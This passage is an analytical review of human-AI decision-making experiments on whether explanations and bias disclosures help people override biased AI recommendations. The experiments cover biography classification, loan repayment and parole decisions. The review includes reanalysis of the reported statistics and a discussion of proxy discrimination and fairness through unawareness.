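The published results appear to cover only 12 of the 14 biographies. In each group, correct adherence and detrimental overrides, which together include every decision where the AI was right, make up 50% of decisions. This matches 6 correct recommendations out of 12, but not 8 out of 14. The results therefore seem to leave out the two people whom the AI correctly classified against the stereotype.

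The lead author's dissertation, *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making* (Schöffer, 2023), supports this reading. It reports the same p-values for overrides of wrong recommendations about men as for participants' errors on men teachers. The p-values would match if both measures covered only the three men teachers whom the AI had misclassified.

Participants' accuracy is easy to interpret when the AI is right half the time. Following every recommendation would score 50%, as would overriding every one, and tossing a coin would score 50% on average. To do better, participants had to override more wrong recommendations than correct ones. Accuracy would be harder to interpret with a more accurate AI because, as Schöffer points out, people can then improve simply by following it more often.

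| Share of decisions | No explanation | Task-relevant highlights | Gendered highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| All overrides | 40.4% | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| Corrective overrides | 25.0% | 23.0% | 25.7% |
| Detrimental overrides | 15.5% | 16.0% | 17.8% |

Participants had some ability to spot errors. Without explanations, they overrode about 50% of the wrong recommendations and 31% of the right ones. Explanations did not improve this ability. Participants overrode 46% of wrong recommendations and 32% of right ones with task-relevant highlights, and 51% and 36% with gendered highlights. They made 1.6 corrective overrides for every detrimental one without explanations, and 1.4 with either kind of highlight.

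People who saw gendered highlights overrode significantly more of the AI's correct recommendations than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.012), but not significantly more of its wrong ones (p = 0.485). If the highlights had helped them find the AI's mistakes, we would expect the reverse.

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.260). The experiment may have been too small to detect a benefit, but a large one is unlikely. With about 200 people per group, the reported standard deviations give a rough 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy of −5 to 0 percentage points for task-relevant highlights and −4 to +1 for gendered highlights. Accuracy also did not change significantly for men's or women's biographies separately. The result fits a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and others, cited by Schoeffer and colleagues, which suggests that explanations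 did not significantly improve accuracy in most experiments.

### How the gap between men and women changed

Explanations could still affect fairness without affecting accuracy if they changed whose cases people got wrong. The next table gives participants' error rates for each group and the gaps in percentage points.

| Error | No explanation | Task-relevant highlights | Gendered highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
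| Men teachers called professors | 58.9% | 67.0% | 60.4% |
| Women teachers called professors | 39.9% | 47.1% | 44.2% |
| **Gap among teachers** | **19.0** | **19.9** | **16.2** |
| Women professors called teachers | 41.3% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| Men professors called teachers | 21.9% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| **Gap among professors** | **19.3** | **24.1** | **9.7** |

Gendered highlights halved the gap among professors and slightly reduced the gap among teachers. Task-relevant highlights widened both gaps. The recommendations were identical throughout, so any systematic differences between the groups must come from the explanations.

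These changes are not equally well supported. Gendered highlights reduced the gap among professors because participants misclassified fewer women (p = 0.083) and more men (p = 0.078), but neither change meets the usual 0.05 threshold. In the dissertation, Schöffer tests the four error rates but not the gaps between them. Together, the two changes are stronger evidence of a narrower gap than either is alone, but how much stronger depends on how closely each participant's errors on men and women are correlated.

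The evidence that task-relevant highlights widened the gap is also mixed. Among professors, the gap grew by 4.8 points because participants misclassified fewer men (p = 0.047), while the rate for women barely changed. Among teachers, it grew by only 0.9 points, which is weak evidence.

Schoeffer and colleagues write that people who were shown task-relevant highlights reinforced the AI's stereotypes. This fits the results for men, because these participants more often accepted the recommendation "professor", whether or not it was right. It fits the results for women less well, because the same participants more often overrode the AI when it had correctly identified a woman as a teacher (47.1% compared with 39.9%, p = 0.013), which goes against the stereotype.

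More simply, participants who saw explanations called more people professors. They did so for 75% of men's biographies and 53% of women's, compared with about 69% and 49% without explanations. The increase was larger for men, so the gap grew. Even without explanations, participants tended to change recommendations from teacher to professor, and they overrode correct recommendations more often for women teachers than for men professors. Of the two people whom the AI had correctly classified against the stereotype, they also overrode the recommendation more often for the man teacher than for the woman professor.

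### What the AI would have done alone

On the 12 biographies that count towards the results, the AI called every man a professor and every woman a teacher. It therefore misclassified every male teacher and every female professor but no one else, so the error rates for men and women differed by 100 percentage points in each occupation. On all 14 biographies, the AI was right about one of the four male teachers and one of the four female professors, so each gap was 75 points.

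Participants who saw no explanations had gaps of about 19 points on the 12 biographies. Even if every participant had misclassified the people in the other two, the gaps on all 14 would have been about 29 points among teachers and 34 among professors, still less than half the AI's.

People removed most of the AI's disparity without seeing any explanation. Among professors, the gap was 100 points for the AI alone and 19 points for people who saw its recommendations without highlights. Task-relevant highlights widened people's gap by about 5 points, to 24. A comparison with the AI alone would have made even these highlights look like a success.

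The experiment had no group working without the AI, so it cannot show where the remaining 19 points came from. Participants may have absorbed some of the AI's bias or already held the same stereotypes.

The AI's 100-point gap is also weak evidence of how either model would perform on ordinary biographies, because the researchers chose cases with stereotyped errors. The 50% accuracy isn't typical either, given the models' F1 scores on the wider dataset.

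The selection affects how to read the fairness results as well. On these 12 biographies, overriding the AI always meant calling a man a teacher or a woman a professor. Every override therefore went against the stereotype, whether or not it was correct. Each gap is 100 points minus two override rates, one for men and one for women:

gap among teachers = 100 − overrides for men teachers − overrides for women teachers,

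gap among professors = 100 − overrides for women professors − overrides for men professors.

Since there were three biographies of each kind, the average of the two gaps depends only on the overall override rate:

average gap = 100 − 2 × override rate.

The published figures fit this formula. Override rates of 40.4%, 39.0% and 43.5% give average gaps of about 19, 22 and 13 points, matching the average gaps in the table. Someone who made each decision by coin toss would override half the recommendations and have an expected gap of zero in each occupation, but would be right only 50% of the time.

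In this experiment, then, the average gap is another measure of the number of overrides. This supports the paper's point that a disparity can shrink without better judgement. It also limits what the experiment can show about other settings, because more overrides could widen a gap as well as narrow it if an AI made errors in both directions.

Schoeffer and colleagues offer some evidence that gendered highlights led people to resist stereotypes in particular, not just to override the AI more. They found no difference in overrides between the groups when the AI had gone against the stereotype, but this evidence is thin because it comes from only two biographies, one of a man and one of a woman.

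### Fairness ratings and the number of overrides

After classifying the biographies, participants who had seen explanations rated three statements from 1 to 5: that the AI's procedures were free of bias, that they upheld ethical and moral standards, and that it was fair to consider the highlighted words. The average rating was 3.53 with task-relevant highlights and 2.54 with gendered highlights. Participants who saw no explanations did not rate the statements, because they had no information about the AI's procedures.

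People who gave lower fairness ratings overrode the AI more often, from 31% of recommendations on average among those with the highest ratings to 52% among those with the lowest. Among people who saw gendered highlights, as ratings fell, corrective and detrimental overrides increased at about the same rate, so lower ratings did not go with better overrides.

This matches the mechanism that Schoeffer and colleagues proposed in 2022, in which people see that the model uses gendered words, consider it unfair, and reject more of its recommendations. They suggest that gendered highlights may have this effect because they make a possible problem easy to see, even though they don't help anyone check whether a particular person is a professor. They call this explanation speculative.

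The experiment provides weaker evidence for this mechanism than for the effect of the highlights, because the researchers randomly assigned the highlights but not people's opinions of the AI. They also asked for ratings at the end, to avoid influencing decisions. People may therefore have rated the AI as less fair because they had disagreed with it on many biographies, which could explain part of the association between ratings and overrides.

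If the mechanism is right, developers can use explanations to influence how often staff follow a model. On these biographies, the two models made the same recommendations and had the same disparity, yet people overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when they saw gendered highlights than task-relevant ones (p = 0.005). A developer who wanted fewer overrides could show explanations that leave gender out. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed how to construct misleading explanations of this kind by replacing sensitive features with correlated ones that look legitimate.

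### The reply that gendered highlights worked

Supporters of explanations can reply that the gendered highlights worked as intended. The model relied on gendered words, LIME revealed this, and people judged the model less fair and overrode it more. The gap among professors fell from 19.3 points to 9.7, with no significant loss of accuracy. A bank or employer that wants to reduce that gap may not care whether its staff get better at spotting individual errors.

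Schoeffer and colleagues accept that gendered highlights improved distributive fairness by their measure, but they point out that the highlights moved errors from women to men without reducing the overall error rate. When participants saw gendered highlights, they misclassified about 5 fewer of every 100 women professors and 5 more of every 100 men professors. With men and women weighted equally, the error rate for professors stayed at about 32%.

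The benefit appeared only when the explanation showed gendered words. When the same recommendations came with task-relevant highlights, the gap among professors was 24.1 points. The AI was still calling the same women professors teachers, but nothing in the explanation prompted people to object. Decision-makers who intervene only when they see a suspicious word will miss disparities that arise from words that look legitimate.

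In their February 2023 preprint *On Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl traced the problem to fairness through unawareness, the idea that a model is fair if it does not use sensitive features. They argued that explanations can improve fairness only if people apply this idea by rejecting recommendations that use such features. They considered the idea flawed because avoiding sensitive features is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal outcomes.

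This answer is a strong objection to the general claim that showing people feature-based explanations makes decisions fairer. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that explanations can reduce a disparity when a model visibly relies on gender and its errors follow gender stereotypes, and the results give that claim some support. But an organisation that has already removed gendered inputs from its model will probably give its staff explanations more like the task-relevant ones, which did not help.

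De-Arteaga has summarised the findings more strongly than the figures justify. Gallaga quotes her in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary published by the University of Texas, as saying that the explanations don't "lead humans to make better quality decisions or fairer decisions". The claim about quality fits the accuracy results, and the claim about fairness is true of the task-relevant highlights. With gendered highlights, however, the decisions did become fairer by the experiment's own measure, although the statistical evidence is modest.

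### How far the results apply

Each participant saw only one kind of highlight, so that the researchers could measure opinions of the AI at the end. Asking after every biography might have influenced the next decision. In ordinary use, an explanation might highlight "she" beside "research", or show gendered words for some people and not others. Schoeffer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect that people's reliance would still depend on whether they see sensitive features, but the experiment did not test mixed explanations.

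They also caution against assuming the same effects would occur elsewhere. Schöffer is blunter in the dissertation and does not claim that the results must carry over to any other setting. The participants were lay people doing one task for small bonuses. Experienced recruiters might know more about how professors and teachers describe themselves. They would also face greater consequences for a bad decision, which might lead them either to check the AI more carefully or to defer to it.

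The task also gave people little chance to use knowledge the AI lacked, because they read the same short text that the models had processed. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, by contrast, could compare a score with what they had heard on the phone and seen in the family's records. An explanation might be more useful to people with such information, because it could show them which part of the AI's reasoning to check. The biography experiment neither supports nor rules out that possibility.

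The small number of biographies is another limitation. With 600 participants, the researchers could estimate fairly precisely how people responded to these particular cases. But each error rate covers only three biographies, which the researchers chose by hand, so one unusual biography or striking highlighted word could noticeably affect a gap between error rates. Solving this problem would require repeating the experiment with new biographies rather than adding participants.

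The researchers used LIME and did not test SHAP. This probably matters less than it would with a complex model, because both methods would be explaining a simple sum of word weights and would probably highlight similar words. Participants saw only coloured text, so the results may not carry over to the numerical scores or bar charts that a loan officer might see.

Schoeffer and colleagues offer their design as a blueprint for testing other explanations and tasks. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment on parole decisions, showing people a visual explanation of the AI's possible ethnic bias rather than LIME or SHAP. The 48 non-expert participants each made decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus bias explanations.

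People who saw the bias explanations showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias than people deciding alone. But the improvement in fairness was only marginal compared with the same kind of AI advice without explanations, which is the comparison that isolates their effect. The experiment used a different task, explanations and recommendations from the biography study, so it is not a replication. Daish and colleagues simulated recommendations that were deliberately balanced, and used a random number generator to decide how biased the AI would appear. The AI's errors in the biography experiment consistently followed gender stereotypes, which made that experiment a more direct test of whether people can correct a biased model.

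## The case for adding information about group disparities and proxies

Supporters of a third view accept the results of the biography experiment but attribute them to what the explanations left out. A highlighted word or a SHAP value doesn't show how often the model approves men and women, or whether a harmless-looking input is a proxy for gender. These supporters argue that people who knew these things could better judge which recommendations to doubt.

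Researchers have tried giving decision-makers two kinds of additional information. A bias disclosure states that the model's outcomes differ between groups. A correlation disclosure lists which inputs are correlated with a protected characteristic, for instance which colleges have mostly women students.

The loan example shows why someone might want to combine these disclosures with explanations. Suppose the officer learns that the model approves 60% of men and 40% of women. The officer now knows that women fare worse, but not which refusals to reverse. Gender alone hardly helps, because 20 of the 60 refused women would have repaid (33%), compared with 12 of the 40 refused men (30%). If the officer approved refused women at random, women's approval rate would rise, but about two of every three new loans would not be repaid. In principle, the disclosure identifies the group, and SHAP values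 identify the refusals in which gender, or a proxy for it, lowered the score enough to cause the refusal.

### A loan experiment with two kinds of bias

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested this combination in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* with 350 US participants recruited through Prolific. They judged from borrowers' profiles on Prosper, a website for small loans, whether each borrower would repay on time. An AI had predicted either "Complete" or "Late" for every borrower. Participants answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a neutral answer as agreement with the AI.

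US law bars lenders from considering gender, so the Prosper records don't include it. The researchers assigned genders to the borrowers so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. They then trained two kinds of logistic regression model, one that used gender directly and one that used the borrower's university instead. The second kind's bias was indirect, because some of the universities were women's colleges. All the universities were liberal arts colleges of similar rank, so that prestige would not distort the results. The other inputs that participants saw were at most weakly correlated with gender.

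Each participant worked with one kind of model. They judged ten borrowers, received a disclosure, and then judged ten more. Each set of ten had five women and five men. The AI predicted that two women and three men in each set would repay on time, so its approval rates were 40% for women and 60% for men. Goyal and colleagues measured demographic parity as the ratio of the women's rate to the men's. The AI's ratio was about 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule.

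Some participants saw an explanation beside each prediction, a bar chart showing how far each input pushed the prediction towards "Complete" or "Late". The researchers computed each bar by multiplying the model's weight for that input by the borrower's value. This method is closely related to LIME and SHAP but is not the same as either. For a linear model with independent inputs, a SHAP value is the input's weight times the difference between the borrower's value and the average value. A loan officer would probably read a chart of SHAP values in much the same way.

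Everyone received the bias disclosure after judging the first ten borrowers. It described the four-fifths rule and gave the AI's approval rates for the men and women in that group. About half of the people working with the university model also received the correlation disclosure, a chart that ranked the colleges from most associated with women to most associated with men. The rest read a general warning that models can discriminate through proxies, with an example about zip codes and race, so even the people who received "only" the bias disclosure had a hint about what to look for.

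### What the explanations did on their own

Before any disclosure, explanations helped people notice direct bias. Participants who saw that the model used gender rated it 0.89 points less fair on a five-point scale than participants who saw no explanation. They were also 33 percentage points more likely to cite unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the AI. With the university model, explanations had no significant effect on either measure. People could see that a women's college counted against an applicant, but most did not connect this with gender.

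Yet explanations made decisions less equal with both models. The parity ratio was 0.13 lower with the gender model and 0.10 lower with the university model. The approval rate for women fell by 13 and 7 percentage points respectively, while the rate for men did not change significantly. Each set contained five women, so for every three participants, about two more women were refused with the gender model and one more with the university model. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people rationalise the AI's predictions rather than challenge them.

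The participants' comments fit the figures. Some people who saw gender in the chart wrote that they were trying to ignore it, and those who mentioned gender when judging a woman tended to answer "Complete" or stay neutral. With the university model, people without explanations relied on their own ideas about which colleges were good, while those with explanations tended to follow the model on this. One of them wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college".

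Accuracy rose by about 4 points with the gender model and 2 with the university model, but the study's design made this likely. The researchers had assigned genders so that fewer women repaid, so someone who judged every borrower correctly would have a parity ratio of about 0.67, the same as the AI's. Moving closer to the AI's treatment of women therefore tended to raise accuracy and lower parity. Participants who ignored gender, as the law requires of lenders, would lose accuracy.

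This also limits what the experiment can show about error rates. With the gender model, participants who saw explanations wrongly predicted late repayment at an overall rate 7 points higher. Most of these extra errors probably affected women, because only women's approvals fell significantly. But Goyal and colleagues do not report error rates separately for men and women, so their fairness evidence covers only demographic parity. They also had to estimate the correct answers as probabilities, because the borrowers' genders and universities were invented.

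### What the disclosures added

The table gives the estimated change in the parity ratio for each comparison. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes, based on a threshold of p = 0.0175, which corrects for the number of tests.

| Comparison | Gender model | University model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations, before any disclosure | −0.13* | −0.10* |
| Adding bias disclosure, without explanations | +0.09 | +0.04 |
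| Adding bias and correlation disclosure, without explanations | – | +0.06 |
| Adding bias disclosure, with explanations | +0.09 | +0.10* |
| Adding bias and correlation disclosure, with explanations | – | +0.16* |
| Explanations and bias disclosure, compared with neither | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Explanations and both disclosures, compared with neither | – | +0.03 |

Without explanations, neither disclosure changed parity significantly, but the correlation disclosure did change opinions. People who received it along with the bias disclosure rated the university model 0.42 points less fair than before, and the share citing unfairness as a reason for disagreement rose by 16 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these participants knew the model was unfair but lacked the information to overturn particular predictions.

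Participants who had explanations responded more to the disclosures. With the university model, parity rose by 0.10 after the bias disclosure and by 0.16 after both disclosures, because approvals of women rose by 7 and 10 points while approvals of men stayed about the same. Accuracy fell by one or two points. With the gender model, approvals of women rose significantly, by 8 points, but the rise in parity was not significant (p = 0.046).

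It is less clear how much naming the women's colleges contributed to the improvement. The estimate for both disclosures is 0.06 higher than for the bias disclosure alone, but the standard errors are large enough that chance could explain the difference. The correlation disclosure had a clearer effect on what people noticed. Among participants with explanations, the share citing unfairness rose by 22 points after both disclosures and by 3 points after the bias disclosure alone. One participant who had not received the chart suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to tell whether the prediction was discriminatory.

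These results are weak evidence that disclosures work only alongside explanations. With the gender model, the bias disclosure raised parity by 0.09 whether or not people had explanations. With the university model, the two disclosures together raised it by 0.16 with explanations and 0.06 without. The 0.10 difference has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so it could easily be chance. The groups without explanations were also smaller, which made it harder for any effect to reach significance. They also had less lost parity to regain, because no explanation had lowered it in the first round.

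The experiment also had no group that judged the second ten borrowers without a disclosure. Between the two rounds, everyone answered a survey that asked whether the AI was fair to both genders. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or from the survey prompting people to think about fairness.

### Whether the combination beats having neither

In this experiment, explanations and disclosures together did not produce more equal decisions than recommendations alone. Compared with people who saw neither explanations nor disclosures, parity changed by between −0.03 and +0.03, and none of these changes was significant. For people who saw explanations and both disclosures with the university model, a rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.04 to +0.10. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but the best estimate is that the disclosures mostly undid the harm from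 the explanations.

People given all the information recognised the bias more often. Their fairness ratings were 1.01 points lower with the gender model and 0.27 or 0.46 points lower with the university model, depending on the disclosure. As in the biography experiment, a lower opinion of the model did not ensure a better result.

Comparing people who received only a disclosure with people who also received explanations would show whether the explanations made decisions more equal. Goyal and colleagues do not report this comparison, but subtracting their estimates gives a rough answer. With the gender model, disclosure alone changed parity by +0.09, and disclosure with explanations changed it by +0.01, so adding explanations changed it by about −0.08. The same subtraction for the university model gives −0.07 with the bias disclosure and −0.03 with both disclosures. All three differences are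 too uncertain to show harm, but they suggest that people who already knew about the bias gained little from seeing the model's inputs.

Comments from the second round show some of the reasons. Some participants did what the third view predicts and overrode a refusal because the model had counted a women's college heavily against the applicant. Others mentioned the bias but still accepted the prediction or gave a neutral answer, which counted as agreeing with the AI. Some could not remember which colleges were which. One person reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". A participant who saw no explanations found a suspicious case by comparing applicants, and overrode a "Late" prediction for a woman after recalling that the AI had predicted "Complete" for a man in the same occupation.

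Participants judged borrowers one at a time, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made it hard to decide which women most deserved a second look. A bank could let its staff compare applicants before deciding. But the experiment's proxy was unusually easy to disclose, because one input carried nearly all the information about gender. A chart covering dozens of weak proxies would be harder to remember and apply.

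A more basic objection is that an organisation that can measure a disparity well enough to disclose it could often change the model instead. Goyal and colleagues agree that this would be better, but point out that many organisations only have access to a model's outputs, and that attempts to remove bias can be superficial. They recommend explanations and disclosures for helping people notice bias, but did not find the combination effective for making decisions fairer. They think disclosures may help put explanations in context if an organisation is going to show explanations anyway.

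### Showing the model's bias beside each decision

Participants in the loan experiment had to remember the disclosure while they judged the next ten borrowers. In the parole experiment by Daish and colleagues, people saw a chart of the AI's ethnic bias when they made their decisions. *Raising User Awareness of Bias-Leakage via Proxies in AI Models* (2023), a work-in-progress paper, similarly proposed showing decision-makers how bias leaks through proxy features.

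The chart looks like a SHAP plot but answers a different question. A red line marks the size and direction of the model's overall bias. Horizontal bars show how much each input contributes to that bias, and a pop-up note describes the consequences for people. Daish and colleagues describe how a developer could compute such a chart for a real model. The method starts from positive predictive value, which here means the proportion of people predicted to reoffend who actually do. The model's bias is the difference in this value between two groups:

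S = PPV(majority) − PPV(minority).

To find how much one input contributes to the bias, the developer shuffles its values among the candidates many times, recalculates the difference between groups each time, and subtracts the average from the original difference. Suppose that among the candidates whom a model predicts will reoffend, 70% of the white candidates and 50% of the Black candidates do. If shuffling the number of prior crimes reduces this 20-point bias to an average of 5 points, that input contributes 15 points. Unlike a SHAP value, the result depends on people's true outcomes, but it describes the whole model and so doesn't identify the candidates whom the bias affected.

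The charts in the experiment showed randomly generated bias, either low or high, with a threshold initially set at 20%, rather than the bias of a real model. The balanced recommendations were right half the time for each sex and ethnic group, so the AI had no group disparity to correct, and the bias on the chart was unrelated to its actual errors. The experiment can show whether a warning about bias changes how evenly people treat candidates, but not whether people can use the warning to correct a biased model. It also did not test LIME or SHAP.

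The candidates' profiles came from Broward County records, as in the experiment by Dodge and colleagues. To remove the link between race and criminal history, the researchers paired each criminal history with every combination of sex and ethnicity, and added photographs. As a result, men and women were equally likely to have reoffended, as were Black and white candidates. Someone who judged every case correctly would therefore also have achieved demographic parity, which was not true in the loan experiment.

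Each of the 48 participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI's recommendations and 32 with recommendations and bias charts, in varying order. For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the absolute gap between groups on several measures. The table shows average gaps in percentage points.

| Gap between groups | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
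| Accuracy, by ethnicity | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Parole denials, by sex | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Parole denials, by ethnicity | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Wrongful denials, by sex | 29.2 | 22.9 | 12.9 |
| Wrongful denials, by ethnicity | 39.6 | 19.8 | 17.0 |

The gaps shrank at every step, and seven of the ten fairness measures differed significantly across the three arrangements. The exceptions were the ethnic gap in missed reoffenders and both gaps in positive predictive value. The result for the ethnic gap in positive predictive value is awkward, because the chart displayed that gap.

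In their abstract, Daish and colleagues call the bias chart's improvement in fairness over AI advice alone marginal, but in their conclusion they say that decisions were significantly fairer. The reported tests do not support the stronger statement. For each fairness measure, they give one p-value covering all three arrangements, which could be significant only because people did worse without AI advice. They report no separate test of whether the chart reduced any of these gaps compared with AI advice alone.

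Even "marginal" may be too strong, because participants made different numbers of decisions in each arrangement, and chance tends to produce larger accuracy gaps when there are fewer decisions. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, about the average in this experiment, will often judge three of four men correctly but only two of four women, or the reverse, which is a gap of 25 points. If each decision has an independent 60% chance of being right, the expected gap is about 27 points with four people of each sex, 19 with eight and 14 with sixteen. The actual gaps were about 25, 17 and 11. The number of decisions could therefore account for the whole decline, even if the chart had no effect.

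Daish and colleagues checked for this problem before the experiment by running a simulation with synthetic data, and found that the unequal numbers did not add significant variability. That is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above, although the calculation treats all decisions alike and real ones differ in difficulty. The gaps between men and women also shrank about as much as the ethnic gaps, even though the chart mentioned only ethnic bias, which seems to be another reason for doubt. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of decisions would show whether the effect is real.

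The results for decision quality are mixed. Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout, but participants' positive predictive value rose. This is the proportion of their parole denials that involved someone who went on to reoffend. It was 45% when participants decided alone, 53% with unexplained AI advice and 63% with the bias chart. For this measure, the researchers compared the arrangements in pairs, and the improvement from 53% to 63% was significant (p = 0.029).

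But the 45% figure is odd. Half of the candidates reoffended, so if participants were right about 60% of all cases, more than half of their combined denials must have been right. An average across participants can be lower if some people deny parole to only one or two candidates and get those wrong. This is more likely with 8 decisions than with 32, so some of the apparent improvement may again reflect the number of decisions.

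The chart did not significantly reduce automation bias, which the researchers measured as how often people agreed with the AI. Agreement was 58.9% without the chart and 56.6% with it (p = 0.305). The chart also made the system harder to use, lowering its score on a standard usability scale of 0 to 100 from 72.8 with AI advice alone to 65.2. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and the group it harmed 60% of the time. Daish and colleagues consider this a high degree of understanding, but a reviewer who misidentifies the harmed group could make the bias worse.

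### Information about outcomes without an AI recommendation

Two other experiments help separate the effect of information about outcomes from that of information about features, although neither involved people overriding an AI.

In *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People*, Yang, Yamashita and colleagues (2024) told people about disparities in their own decisions. They first asked 459 people in Japan to each predict either income or credit risk for 100 profiles. They continued with 99 whose decisions favoured white people in the income task or men in the credit task. They then told all 99 their own rates, for example that they had predicted a high income for 25.4% of white people and 12.2% of others.

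For 49 of the participants, the system added guidance. It pointed out people whom the participant should have judged differently to be fair, and showed two coloured lists of attributes, one for the criteria the participant seemed to be using and one for the criteria of a fairer model. This display is a feature-based explanation of the participant's own judgement. Participants alternated between feedback and short tests five times before a final test of 100 profiles.

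Unfairness, measured by demographic parity, fell for many people in both groups, with no significant difference in improvement between them. Adding information about features to information about outcomes therefore had no detectable benefit, which is consistent with the subtraction from the loan experiment. The guidance did make people think more about what fairness required. Eleven of the 49 saw discrepancies between the system's standard and their own ideas of fairness. One objected to predicting a high income for someone because they came from Taiwan and a low one for someone from the United States.

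The experiment cannot show how much the rates themselves helped, because everyone received them. Yang and colleagues also chose people for their high unfairness scores on the first test, and such people tend to score lower on a second test even if nothing has changed. The researchers also told everyone to equalise the rates and offered a bonus for doing well on both accuracy and fairness. Loan officers who learn about a disparity may have neither that instruction nor that incentive.

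Disparity information had a larger effect when people could change the model. In *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows* (Li and Toxtli-Hernández, 2026), lay people had ten minutes to build a model that predicted mortgage approvals. Half of the 34 participants in the analysis saw only the model's performance. The others also got a warning when they selected race, gender or ethnicity as an input, and a chart showing how often the finished model correctly predicted approval in each group.

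People who received the warning and chart included an average of 1.12 of the three sensitive features, compared with 2.35 for the rest. Their models had an average equal-opportunity gap of 0.047, compared with 0.142. The experiment was small and cannot separate the effect of the chart from that of the warning. Still, it illustrates how model builders can respond to a disparity by removing an input, which changes every later prediction, while reviewers have to find the affected cases one by one.

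### Explanations that name the proxy

Participants in the loan experiment had to remember which colleges were women's colleges and look for them in each chart. An explanation could instead point out the proxy in each case where it mattered. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proposes a way to do this with formal logic.

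Their method uses abductive explanations. SHAP gives every input a score, whereas an abductive explanation is a set of facts about a person, none of them unnecessary, that guarantees the model's decision whatever the values of the other inputs. To find one, a program starts with all the facts the model is given about the person, leaves out each in turn, and puts it back only if the decision could then change. A decision can have several such explanations, and the order in which the program tries the facts determines which one it finds.

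Sonna and Grastien then add background knowledge, meaning rules that hold for the people in the data. Their example uses a simplified version of a German credit dataset. A man called Yahya receives a good credit rating, and the explanation lists his age, savings, loan length, loan purpose (a car) and marital status (single). It doesn't mention gender, but no woman in this dataset is both single and borrowing to buy a car, so the explanation can apply only to men. Sonna and Grastien therefore classify it as a factor of proxy discrimination. A SHAP chart might show "single" and "car" raising Yahya's score, but a loan officer would have no reason to connect them with gender.

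A decision that relies on a proxy may still be fair, so Sonna and Grastien next look for a counterpart, an explanation that would apply to a woman with equivalent qualifications. They hold fixed the facts they regard as independent of gender (here age, savings and loan length) and let the others differ. The model also gives a good rating to a woman who matches Yahya on those three facts and is not single, so they conclude that the decision about Yahya was biased but fair. To reach this conclusion, someone must first decide which facts are independent of gender and what counts as an equivalent qualification. Two banks could disagree about either and reach different verdicts on the same decision.

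The definition of a proxy is also strict: in some context, one input must be enough to infer the protected characteristic with certainty. A single exception in the German data would break the rule about single women and cars. Many of the words in the biography experiment were associated with one gender but not exclusive to it, so this method would not flag them unless some combination of words appeared only in the biographies of women or only in those of men. It would catch a college that admitted only women but could miss one where 95% of the students were women, although the second would be nearly as informative to a model.

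Sonna and Grastien demonstrate the method on worked examples but did not test it with users. They leave studies of larger datasets, and interactive tools for people without technical training, to future work. A natural first user test would be to add a note saying "this college is associated with women" beside the relevant bar in the loan experiment, so that participants would not have to remember the chart. It is unknown whether they would then choose the right predictions to override. With the gender model, the chart already named gender, so nobody had to work out a proxy, yet explanations still lowered parity before the disclosure. Explanations and disclosure together left parity about where it would have been with neither.

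## Does a model's use of a sensitive feature show that its decisions are unfair?

People often treat a sensitive feature in an explanation as a warning and feel reassured when none appears, as participants in the biography experiment seemed to do. They are relying on fairness through unawareness, the idea that a model is fair if it doesn't use sensitive features. If that idea is wrong, reviewers can apply it consistently and still reject fair recommendations and accept unfair ones.

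### Two hiring models

Suppose 50 qualified men and 50 qualified women apply for jobs at a company. Five of the men (10%) and 20 of the women (40%) have a career gap. The company's first model rejects everyone with a gap. It doesn't use gender, but it wrongly rejects four times as many women as men.

The second model keeps the gap rule for men. For women, it replaces that rule with a skills test that fails 10% of qualified people, whatever their gender or career history. This model needs each applicant's gender as an input, and its error rate is the same for both groups.

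| | Uses gender? | Qualified men rejected | Qualified women rejected | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | No | 5 of 50 (10%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 points |
| Second model | Yes | 5 of 50 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 0 points |

The first model shows that leaving out gender is not sufficient for equal error rates, and the second shows that it is not necessary.

SHAP values would lead a recruiter to suspect the wrong model. Suppose a woman has a career gap and passes the test, and SHAP fills in unknown inputs with values from these 100 applicants, regardless of her known inputs. The first model rejects her. Its average score is 0.75, and SHAP attributes the whole fall from 0.75 to 0 to the career gap, so gender gets zero. The second model accepts her, and gender gets +0.25, the largest share of any input. A recruiter who looked for gender in the explanations would therefore question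 her acceptance but not her rejection.

The example does not show that fairness requires using gender, because the company could give everyone the test and reject 10% of each group without knowing anyone's gender. The example also leaves out unqualified applicants, and the company would need to check the error rates for them before claiming equalized odds.

### How other inputs reveal a sensitive feature

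The career gap is a weak proxy for gender. Of the 25 applicants with a gap, 20 are women, but most women don't have one. Other inputs can reveal a sensitive feature almost completely. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call this redundant encoding and describe it as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", in which a decision-maker replaces an explicit test for group membership with another test that is equivalent in practice. In redlining, a well-known case, lenders refuse to serve certain neighbourhoods, often because of the race of the people who live there.

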